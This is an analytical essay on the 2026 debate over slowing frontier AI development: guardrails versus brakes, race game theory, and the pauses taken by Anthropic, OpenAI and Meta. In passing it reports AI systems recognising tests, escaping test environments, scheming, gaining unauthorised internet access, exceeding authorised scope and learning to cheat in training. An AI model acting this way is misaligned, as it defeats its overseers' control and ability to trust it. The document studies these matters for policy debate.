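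None of this shows that the rules would be bad. Kahn compares them to food safety regulations. Big restaurant chains probably find those easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off. A rule against releasing the weights of a dangerous model would remove one of Anthropic's competitors, but it would also prevent a release that nobody could undo. Whether the rule is good depends on how dangerous such models are and how much it would reduce competition, not on why Anthropic wants it.

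### Warnings before a share sale

Some critics see the warnings as advertising. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft papers for a public share offering. These critics argue that warning investors a product might overpower humanity raises the share price, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei would face this accusation.

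Coxon anticipated this objection too, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt." He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Czerniawski answers that raising alarm about AI has become a way to gain celebrity and political influence. That motive is possible, but it is much weaker than the financial one Coxon gave up.

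Amodei cannot make the same defence, since he still runs the company, but he can point out that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero believes Amodei is mostly honest, because he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Karpf agrees that the concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commerce: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." This is a reasonable test of priorities. A company that only wants to look responsible will choose restraint that costs little, such as a 14-day wait. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model costs more, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity. Delaying the share sale would cost more still, but it would make models safer only if public shareholders would otherwise have pushed the company to move faster.

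A financial motive matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check. When Anthropic reports how much of its own research Claude now does, readers have to rely partly on the company's word, and the coming share sale is a good reason to want METR's measurements as well. Readers don't have to trust Amodei to assess his claim that one careless company can endanger everybody, which would be just as strong if Karpf had made it.

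### Warnings that did not come true

Czerniawski also argues from Amodei's record. Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019. The model now looks primitive, it "didn't destroy civilization," and later systems brought advances in medicine and mathematics. Czerniawski argues that people who were wrong before should have to produce evidence before governments act on their next forecast. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport similarly remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

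The engineer's mistake is the more relevant of the two, because the engineer made the same kind of prediction that Coxon and Christiano make now and got the date wrong. OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, not that it would end civilization, so the model's harmlessness is weak evidence about whether future systems might escape control.

Past safety is also weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose each new generation of models had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. There would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five generations passing without one. Someone who initially thought this level of risk and no risk equally likely should, after five safe generations, be about 63% confident that there is no risk. If the risk rises with capability, as Amodei believes, the early generations are even weaker evidence of future safety. By the same arithmetic, a long wait for disaster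 doesn't prove that one is close.

People can check smaller predictions against what has happened. Coxon noted that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested, which once sounded like science fiction. Agents have broken out of test environments at more than one company. Czerniawski accepts that these incidents "demand serious investigation," but he reads them as engineering failures that can be remedied with measures such as better isolation and monitoring. The incidents are evidence for the people who expected AI systems to behave this way, but they do not settle whether the behaviour leads to catastrophe.

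The current warnings also have dates. Amodei gave 6 to 12 months for the arrival of a swarm able to take over the internet, and that period ends in September 2027. If the best agents, tested without safeguards, are nowhere near able to do that by then, his forecast will have failed a kind of test that the GPT-2 episode never provided. If the industry slowed down in the meantime, the result would be harder to interpret.

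## Whether guardrails and brakes are different things

Suleyman says that common rules need not slow developers down, which amounts to claiming that guardrails are not brakes. Sacks claimed the opposite about one rule, predicting that models would wait in a queue to be tested. They could both be right, because a code of conduct and a queue are different measures. In much of the public argument, people have used the words "guardrails" and "brakes" without saying which measures they mean.

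### How people used the words

Clark's remark about the missing brake pedal comes from a longer answer in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026). He wanted to build the pedal to give the world an option. People might one day decide to keep AI's benefits for biology and medicine, he said, but "take a pause on AI research" while society absorbed the changes. According to MyJoyOnline, he also said that the world would eventually need new regulations to be confident in AI systems.

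Clark was asking for a brake, but not yet asking anyone to use it. The brake would be selective, slowing research into better AI while doctors and biologists went on using the AI they had. The Week nevertheless reported that he had called for a global freeze.

The Week also quotes David Krueger, a specialist in responsible AI, who separates the two ideas more clearly. He thinks better regulation would keep AI systems "in their lane" by requiring companies to give each tool a clear purpose and show that it was fit for that purpose. But he says the "safest, sanest" option is to stop racing to make AI smarter, and he wants enforceable international limits on its capabilities. Keeping today's tools to their purposes would not prevent somebody from building a far more dangerous system next year.

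Trump used both "guardrails" and "brakes" within two weeks. On 13 September he played down the warnings about AI but told reporters "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that," according to KIOS. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. About a week later he promised not to hinder or slow the industry's growth, according to iDNES.cz's *Trump se opřel do kritiků umělé inteligence*. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," CBS News reported.

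On 29 September, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to surpass the industrial revolution (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, The Korea Times, 2026). He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation and that self-regulation was very important (*Trump's AI game plan*, Mint).

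These remarks are more consistent than they look. Trump rejected a slowdown every time, and the guardrails he accepted were mostly powers the government already had. But a president is an odd kind of guardrail, because a guardrail on a road stays in one place, where drivers can see it, while a president decides case by case. In a related complaint, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that it urgently needs guardrails too.

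This power can also work as a brake. Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* noted that one of the company's more advanced models had been temporarily banned. While it lasts, a ban holds a model back more completely than anything in Amodei's 14-day trial.

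Amodei supports both guardrails and slowing down. In a September essay that called for a slower pace, he warned of growing damage if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails". In November he wrote of "societal guardrails", speed limits and a control rod. He also compared AI development to the most treacherous stretch of a journey, where people have to both steer in the right direction and slow down.

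### What the comparisons assume

According to an old argument, brakes make cars faster because nobody would dare to drive fast without them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used it in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) to argue that large firms' restrictions on competition could protect long-run growth. Applied to AI, the argument would be that a developer able to stop a runaway agent can safely attempt more, and that banks and hospitals will trust its products sooner.

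The argument assumes that the driver can see a danger in time, that the brakes work at the car's current speed, and that the driver will use them. None of this is certain for AI. OpenAI's models had been scheming for months before the company disclosed it, and a developer in a race may not want to stop even when it sees a reason to. The argument also supports having brakes more than using them now, so it fits Clark's request for a pedal better than Amodei's call to slow down. It will hardly reassure critics who suspect the leading companies of forming a cartel, because Schumpeter was defending restraints on competition.

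In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, when he thought the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 km/h was a fairer figure.

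Slowing down in fog helps if it gives the driver time to notice the edge and turn, but otherwise the car only reaches the edge later. Häggström's conclusion therefore depends on how thick the fog is and whether it will lift. According to The Korea Times, Rahm Emanuel, a Democratic politician and former White House chief of staff, used a similar image. He read the September essay as an admission that people were driving without headlights on a dark, wet road, and his remedy was to turn the lights on.

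Embedded evaluators and risk reports are more like headlights than guardrails or brakes, because they mainly help people see the risks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that letting outsiders look is not the same as slowing down.

Amodei's comparisons don't fit his waiting period very well. A speed limit restricts how fast a car may go at any moment, whereas the wait begins only once a company has finished a frontier model. The wait is closer to a red light, though it doesn't hold back the company's older models.

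He also called the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Control rods absorb some of the neutrons. The reaction holds steady if each split causes exactly one more on average, and grows if it causes more than one.

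A waiting period puts more time between generations of models but does not reduce how much each one improves on the last. Suppose each generation is 1.5 times as productive as the one before. A company that trains three generations a year multiplies its models' productivity by about 3.4 (1.5³), and one that trains two multiplies it by 2.25 (1.5²). The growth is slower but still compounds. To hold it steady, as control rods can, a regulator would have to limit the size of the improvements as well as their timing.

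### A test, and four cases

One way to separate guardrails from brakes is to call a measure a guardrail if a developer can comply and still go as fast as before, and a brake if compliance itself takes time. The table applies this test to four measures that participants in the debate have adopted or proposed.

| Measure | Delay if all goes well | What happens otherwise | What is held up |
|---|---|---|---|
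| Filter on dangerous requests | None | The filter refuses the request | A single answer |
| Test before release | None, if it runs during launch preparations | Release waits for repairs and another test | Customers' access |
| Safety case before training | The time needed to write and review it | Training does not start | The next model |
| Fixed waiting period | The whole period | A regulator may extend it | Research use of the new model |

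A filter is the clearest example of a guardrail. It works while the model is answering, so it doesn't delay the start of training for the next model. But an inadequate filter can delay a release. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, had improved.

A fixed waiting period is the clearest brake, because even excellent safety work does not shorten it, but it is not necessarily a strong one. Gould and Bostock added a waiting period to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the best AI system already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

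The test before release and the safety case are conditional stops. They place little burden on a developer that passes, but a developer that fails cannot take the next step. A failed release test can slow sales without slowing research, while a failed safety case prevents training of the next model from starting.

How much a conditional stop slows development depends mainly on how often developers fail. Suppose every attempt at a safety case has the same chance *p* of failing, and each failure adds 60 days of work. On average, a developer will fail *p*/(1 − *p*) times before succeeding, so the average delay is 60 × *p*/(1 − *p*) days.

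| Chance that an attempt fails | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 days |
| 50% | 60 days |
| 90% | 540 days |

The rule is the same in every row. When one attempt in ten fails, the developer barely notices it. When one in two fails, the average delay is as long as a 60-day wait with no work in between, and when nine in ten fail, it is about a year and a half. Real attempts would not be independent of one another, which could make the delays longer. If developers fail because nobody yet knows how to check for a certain danger, trying again won't help until somebody finds out.

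To tell whether a rule is a guardrail or a brake, one therefore has to forecast how well safety research will go, as well as read the rule. This may explain why people who disagree about pace can support the same kind of rule. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model," so that it could make very confident safety cases. Someone who expects developers to meet that standard nearly every time could support requiring it without thinking of it as pacing.

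Even the part of Amodei's plan that he calls pacing is mostly a conditional stop. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints, where a model that reached a capability threshold could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties. His proposed law works similarly. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would prefer to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. The rule would slow developers only if safety failed to keep up, and Amodei expects it to slow them because he thinks safety is falling behind.

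Suleyman has not endorsed that rule. But if he objected that it would slow developers down, he would have to argue that they would often fail, which would be a reason to worry about their models.

A test also won't slow anyone down if failing it has no consequences. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release, so that it could look for security risks. A developer can decline to take part and go as fast as before. The Atlantic called the order "relatively toothless", as The Week noted. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz has the same worry about the audits in Amodei's plan and wants Anthropic to explain how they would get "teeth".

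### When a safeguard uses up resources

The test in the last section has a weakness. A safeguard can slow a developer without making it wait, by using computing power and staff that could have gone into making models more capable.

Anthropic's filter for information about biological weapons raises the cost of running its models by about 5%, according to Longport's summary of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Amodei published in January. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If a filter increases the computing power needed to serve customers by 5%, the developer needs 3 more units. Taking them from research leaves 37 units there. If research speed is proportional to computing power, a model that took 120 days to develop would then take about 130.

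In this example the filter adds ten days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add seven days to the same cycle if research continued at half speed. The filter, the clearest guardrail on the list, could therefore slow a company more than a measure that everyone calls a brake. It probably doesn't in practice, because a company can pass the filter's cost on to customers or buy more chips, but a measure could slow a company that much and still be a guardrail.

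Skilled people are harder to replace than chips. Parekh reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. They included several of the most senior people working on capabilities. When a reinforcement learning specialist moves to security, the work she would have done on the next model takes longer or doesn't happen, even though no rule sets back a date.

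Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about the company. Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how large the effect is. But it applies to safety measures in general, with no exception for those people call guardrails.

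If every use of resources counted as braking, almost every safeguard would be a brake and the distinction would be useless. A better test seems to be whether the developer could regain its old speed by spending money. The developer in the example can restore its research by paying for 3 more units of computing power. It can also replace transferred staff, though more slowly, but it cannot pay to shorten a fixed 60-day wait. A safety case falls in between, because the developer can hire more people to write and check it but cannot quickly buy a method that nobody has invented.

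This version of the test also shows which companies a measure would burden most. A rich company can absorb a financial cost more easily than a poor one can. A 60-day delay is the same length for both, but the poorer company may run out of money while it waits.

### What each word hides

The word "guardrails" can obscure the delays they cause. A politician who promises guardrails but no slowdown has not explained what happens to a model that fails its test two days before launch. The test can protect people only if the launch waits, and in that case the guardrail is partly a brake.

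The word "guardrail" also suggests that a safeguard, once built, keeps working. But engineers design road guardrails for vehicles up to a certain weight and speed, and a heavier or faster one may break through. AI safeguards have similar limits. A monitor that reliably catches misbehavior by today's model may miss it in next year's, and the faster capabilities grow, the sooner the monitor needs replacing. Amodei supports pacing for this reason, and hopes it will give risk prevention "time to keep up". Even someone who wants only guardrails therefore has some reason to care how fast capabilities grow.

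The word "brakes" can obscure the fact that how developers train models matters as well as how fast they do it. Two developers might discover that their training environments reward agents for cheating. One repairs the environments and goes on producing a new model every four months. The other slows to one model every eight months but leaves the environments as they are. The second developer is slower, yet every model it trains still learns to cheat. Amodei recognises this when he writes that developers must make "wise use of the time we gain", but a law that only made them wait would not ensure that they did.

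Word choices like these can affect what governments do. *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of metaphors in AI policy by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced how governments regulated the internet. Lawmakers will probably ask what companies should be forbidden to do if they picture a missing guardrail, and who should be able to stop companies if they picture a missing brake.

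Opinion polls have the same problem. If more people support "guardrails" than "slowing down", they may prefer the first word, or they may have imagined a different policy. Asking whether the government should keep safety rules "even if" development slows does not separate the two either, because one answer combines support for the rules with tolerance of the delay. To isolate the effect of the word, a pollster would have to describe one measure, such as a 60-day wait before research use, call it a guardrail for a random half of the sample and a brake for the other half, and compare the answers.

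Both metaphors also assume a single car. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) found that agreeing on "who controls the brakes" was proving harder than arguing about the accelerator. Even if several people are reaching for a car's brake pedal, the car slows down once one of them presses it. But there are several frontier AI developers, and when one slows down, the others can keep going.

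## Whether one company can slow down alone

Favaro and Clark thought in June that a laboratory that paused alone would mainly let another take the lead. Sacks and Zuckerberg think a careful company can slow down alone and still do well. The two sides disagree about the payoffs, which are what a company gains or loses by slowing down, depending on whether its rivals follow. A small game makes this disagreement easier to see.

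### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race. If both make the same choice, their relative positions stay the same, but racing is riskier, so each earns 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that slows down while the other races earns 0. The right choice depends on what a company earns by racing alone.

If racing alone scores 4, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing see AI development this way, but it disputes the payoffs they assume. It argues that racing increases the danger to the racer too and makes opponents more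 likely to race.

Racing alone might be worth only 2, perhaps because a lone racer could still cause a disaster that ruins both companies. Each company then wants to do whatever its rival does. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. It therefore expects more from slowing down if *p* is more than one half.

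If a company that slows down alone also gets 2, slowing down is its best choice whatever its rival does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. According to the liability argument, AI companies are in this situation.

| Racing alone pays | Slowing alone pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 0 | Slow down if the rival probably will |
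| 2 | 2 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

Both changes in the last row are necessary. If a careful company earned 2 but a lone racer still earned 4, each company would want to do the opposite of its rival, and one of them would race. Sacks and Zuckerberg's argument therefore holds only if customers and courts reward the careful company and also remove most of the profit from recklessness.

The heads of two laboratories have described preferences like those in the middle row. In January, at the World Economic Forum, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down only if the others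 did. The exchange is weak evidence, because a company in the top row has reason to say the same thing. Such a company would get a payoff of 4 by persuading its rival to slow down and then racing.

### What the race models add

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how careful teams would be if they were racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

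Teams also differ from the companies in the simple game in how much they mind losing, which is measured as "enmity". If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. If it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning in a rival's place is worth the safety level times the enmity. But with *n* teams, the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its AI 0.01 less likely to work. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals 1 divided by (enmity × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both one half.

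The next table gives the chance of disaster in four such races, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster likelier. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' skills. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader needs only enough speed to keep the second team from overtaking it, so it can be as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 permits a safety level of only 0.2. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that such knowledge can either raise or lower the risk. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are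 close take fewer precautions.

For a company thinking of slowing down alone, the leader's case is the most relevant part of the model, because it shows how a leader can use its lead to be more cautious. Amodei says US frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, which would leave a leader little room for extra caution.

The model makes falling behind especially damaging, because the race has a finish line and the winner takes the prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. A late company then loses some time in the lead, but not everything. It may even benefit by learning from the leader's research and mistakes. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, acknowledged that companies would race to cut safety only if going first brought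 at least a moderate advantage.

Fudenberg and Koh study a race of this longer kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but the leader eventually holds back if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

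Suppose, as a rough example, that each company's profits grow by 4% a year when both race, and that safety can keep up with half that speed. If the companies slow down to stay level with safety, they give up 2 percentage points of growth a year. Both are better off doing so once racing carries more than about a 2% annual risk of disaster. The companies would tolerate risks up to that level, which is high for everybody else to live with, because in the model they care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would slow down more readily.

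The result is more encouraging for a single company than the simple game is. When one company is ahead and the risk is high, it goes some distance past what is safe and then stops, while its rival keeps racing. The leader stops without any promise from the rival because its own capability creates the danger, and waiting gives safety time to catch up. But the leader gives up its lead by waiting, and the pause lasts only if the rival also stops when it draws level.

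Whether a company stops may depend on how soon it can see what its rival is doing. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, a company that learns its rival has stopped can respond by stopping too, but if that news travels too slowly, neither company ever stops. The older finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous is about a different kind of knowledge. In that model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and cannot react to one another's caution.

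These models all assume that companies calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a similar position. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at once, but it built up a risk of disaster that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' taste for risk did not fully explain their choices, because what the opponent did, how the first rounds went and the fear of falling behind also pushed them towards the unsafe option. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the person who took it. If a disaster also hit the rival, people would have less reason to be careful, since their own caution would not protect them from a disaster the other person caused.

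Askell and her colleagues did not conclude that companies are doomed to race. They listed five things that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a number in the two-company game:

- **Trust.** Each company thinks the other will probably slow down, so *p* is high.
- **Shared upside.** The payoff of 3 for slowing down together is larger.
- **Low exposure.** A company that slows down alone loses less, so the 0 is higher.
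- **Low advantage.** Racing alone pays less than 4.
- **Shared downside.** Racing together pays less than 1.

Small changes in the payoffs can matter. In the middle row of the first table, a company needed a better-than-even chance that its rival would slow down. If the payoff for slowing alone were 0.5 instead of 0, a one-in-three chance would be enough. Askell and colleagues also stressed that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing. The authors think regulation, liability and customers have raised the lowest safety standard that drug companies can get away with, even though those companies still race each other to market.

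### Anthropic's changing promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for increasingly dangerous models. The promise had applied regardless of what competitors did. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

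The old promise committed Anthropic to slow down whatever its rivals did, as in the last row of the game. Under the new condition, Anthropic is more like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is careful when its lead is large enough. The condition is weakest in a close race between very capable models, when many people would most want a pause.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. But in the middle row of the game, this policy makes sense for a company that wants a slowdown and doubts it can achieve one alone.

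Anthropic took a similar position in the prospectus for its share sale, which it filed publicly on 26 October. In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to apply across the industry. He also read recursive self-improvement as the company's central business plan, one it expected to need to keep up with its rivals. That is a strong reason not to slow this kind of research alone. Even so, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had already delayed training a new model by more than a month.

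### What companies actually held back

The table lists the pauses, delays and withheld releases by the leading American developers in 2026. The last column shows where each stood in early December.

| Company and action | What continued | Trigger | Length and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos from February | Sales of its other models | Danger of misuse | About four months; ended in June |
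| Meta delayed its Muse agent | Other AI products | Security needed strengthening | Length not given |
| OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, August | Smaller runs, to test safeguards | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models, September | Products already released | An internal model's unauthorised internet access | Length and end unclear |
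| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | GPT-6 Astra stayed available | Internal safety tests | No new date known |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, autumn | Smaller research projects and product launches | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January 2027; in force |
| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, November | Models already released | Misuse detection not yet good enough | Open-ended; in force |

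The companies took these actions without waiting for an agreement, which rules out the most pessimistic reading of the game, that no company ever slows down unless its rivals do. OpenAI said in September that it did not need a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety, according to the Indian outlet DT Next. Altman thought that safety cases and monitoring were expensive, but that pacing was well worth the cost.

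Most of the actions came when the company had its own reasons to stop. An agent that breaks out of a training environment can expose its developer to lawsuits and embarrassment, and might damage the developer's own systems. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which few customers would want. In a case like this, slowing down alone may serve a company better than racing, as Zuckerberg claims. Thomas reported him as saying that holding Muse back had been right for Meta as well as for people.

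Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may not have slowed OpenAI's research much, since within about six weeks Mowshowitz was looking ahead to a version 6.2. OpenAI's pauses in August and September went further because they stopped training itself.

Anthropic's postponement is harder to explain as a reaction to trouble. Amodei said the company acted on its own initiative, not in response to an incident or a credible suspicion of one. But Anthropic also benefits from the security work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the company wanted better protection against theft of its model weights and intellectual property. A thief who copied the weights could erase a lead that had taken months to build. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its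 most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Even a company that cared only about its lead might pay for some of these measures.

The other half of the work, on alignment, has a less obvious return. Anthropic also accepted delays at later stages. According to The Straits Times, it postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, even though the deployment would have helped its own researchers. Anthropic says it will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

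Outsiders cannot independently confirm the length of that delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides when its own security is good enough. The blog's author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also came five weeks before Amodei's essay, in a list of things that might worry investors, where a company has little reason to boast.

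Press accounts overstated the postponement. Hindustan Times wrote that Anthropic had "paused training", but the company had only put off the start of one large run. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay, and Amodei did not announce the hold on general releases until three weeks later.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held back its own. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei wants to slow down.

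The Gemini releases show that Google did not match Anthropic's restraint in its products that autumn. They are much weaker evidence of how Google responded to the training delay, because a model on sale in November was pretrained earlier, probably before Anthropic had told anyone outside the company about its plans. If Google speeds up to exploit the delay, or slows down to match it, the effect will appear in its 2027 models.

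Google competes with Anthropic but also profits when Anthropic does well. It owns non-voting shares in the company, and Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes. This lowers what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity, which should make Google a little less eager to cut corners to win. The autumn's releases do not suggest a large effect.

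Anthropic also went ahead with a launch in the month that OpenAI halted much of its training. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. A company that slows down after an accident should expect its competitors to keep selling, including those that agree with it in principle.

### What waiting cost

The best estimate of what a company loses by holding a model back comes from Anthropic's experience with Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote that by withholding it from February to June the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. He has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but a four-month delay would be a large loss by anyone's estimate in a field where leads last a few months. Anthropic withheld the model mainly to protect other people from its misuse. Mythos is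 therefore stronger evidence than the six-week postponement that a company will accept a loss for safety on its own.

Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. It also warned that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, Hindustan Times reported. These warnings describe how a delay could hurt Anthropic but do not measure any actual harm.

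Revenue figures give the explanation some support. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, which Mowshowitz considered slow growth by its standards. He thinks the company lost ground because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that business is seasonally weaker in those months. If he is right about the models, customers notice within a quarter which developer has the better product, and growth soon slows for a developer that falls behind.

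The same quarter suggests that a short pause costs much less. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and launched Astra some weeks late, yet according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was the one that struggled. This single comparison cannot show what OpenAI would have earned without the pause. Any effect on the models OpenAI was training in August would also come later.

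Slowing down could also waste money on computing power, since a developer pays for its chips whether or not it trains on them. The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's cloud commitments at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which the company cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $5 billion and $7 billion every six weeks. The postponement cost far less than this because Anthropic kept using the chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Anthropic could probably have afforded even the full amount, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Slowing down alone would be riskier for a company with less money.

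The stock market offers only weak evidence that investors reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day that Amodei explained the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors had known about the delay since October, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes. A one-day jump in usage or downloads would be just as hard to interpret, because a product launch or a rival's outage can cause one. Customer numbers over several quarters would be more informative, but they do not exist yet for the November delay.

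### One delay or a slower pace

Most of the actions of 2026 were single delays, in which a company stopped something, fixed what it thought needed fixing, and resumed or planned to resume full speed. A lasting slowdown sets a company back more because it keeps losing ground. Suppose a leader is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week delay cuts its lead to seven weeks, and the lead stays there if both then move at the same speed as before. If the leader instead works 20% more slowly than its rival, it loses more than ten weeks every year, and its lead is gone in 15 months.

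A company may therefore find a single delay worthwhile but be unable to keep up a slower pace permanently. Sacks can cite the record of 2026 as proof that a worried developer is free to stop. Favaro and Clark can answer that their worry was about one company going more slowly for years while the others do not, and that nobody has tried this yet.

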